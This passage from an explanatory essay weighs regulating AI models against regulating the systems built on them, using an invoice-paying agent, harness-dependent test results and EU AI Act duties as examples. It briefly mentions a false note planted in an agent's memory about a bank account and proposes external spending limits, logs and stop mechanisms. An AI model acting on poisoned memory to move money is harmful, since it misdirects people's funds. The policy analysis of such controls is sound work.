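Supporters of rules for models can point out that only a few companies develop the most capable ones, so regulators can examine them. If a model can explain how to build a dangerous weapon, that ability is in its weights, and a thief who copies the weights can use it without the gateway, the spending limits or the approval screen. Testing a model before release can also protect people who will never know they are dealing with an agent built on it.

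The case for regulating systems is that harm often depends on what a model can access. The same model might only draft emails at one company and pay invoices at another. Tests of the model alone can't show whether it can reach the bank or what its memory contains. They can also understate its abilities if customers later use a better harness, as Starace's 28-point difference suggests. Developers can reply that they should test with the best harness available. That would help detect dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't reveal a false note about Brandt's bank account.

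The two levels already overlap in the EU, where the AI Office can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that uncertainty about what counts as a model makes it hard to know who has which duties after a change. OpenAI develops its model and harness together, which adds to that difficulty.

For the invoice agent, rules about access would prevent more harm than another test of the model. A useful rule could require a limit enforced outside the model, a log and a tested way to stop the agent, and apply to any agent that can move money above a certain amount, whatever model it uses. The main objection is that a small company can't afford to run 300 test payments after every update. Its vendor could run many of the common tests once for all customers and publish the failures it finds. The amended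 AI Act has a similar requirement that the original provider disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but only to a company that has taken over as provider of a high-risk system. The invoice company has no such right because its agent only pays suppliers.
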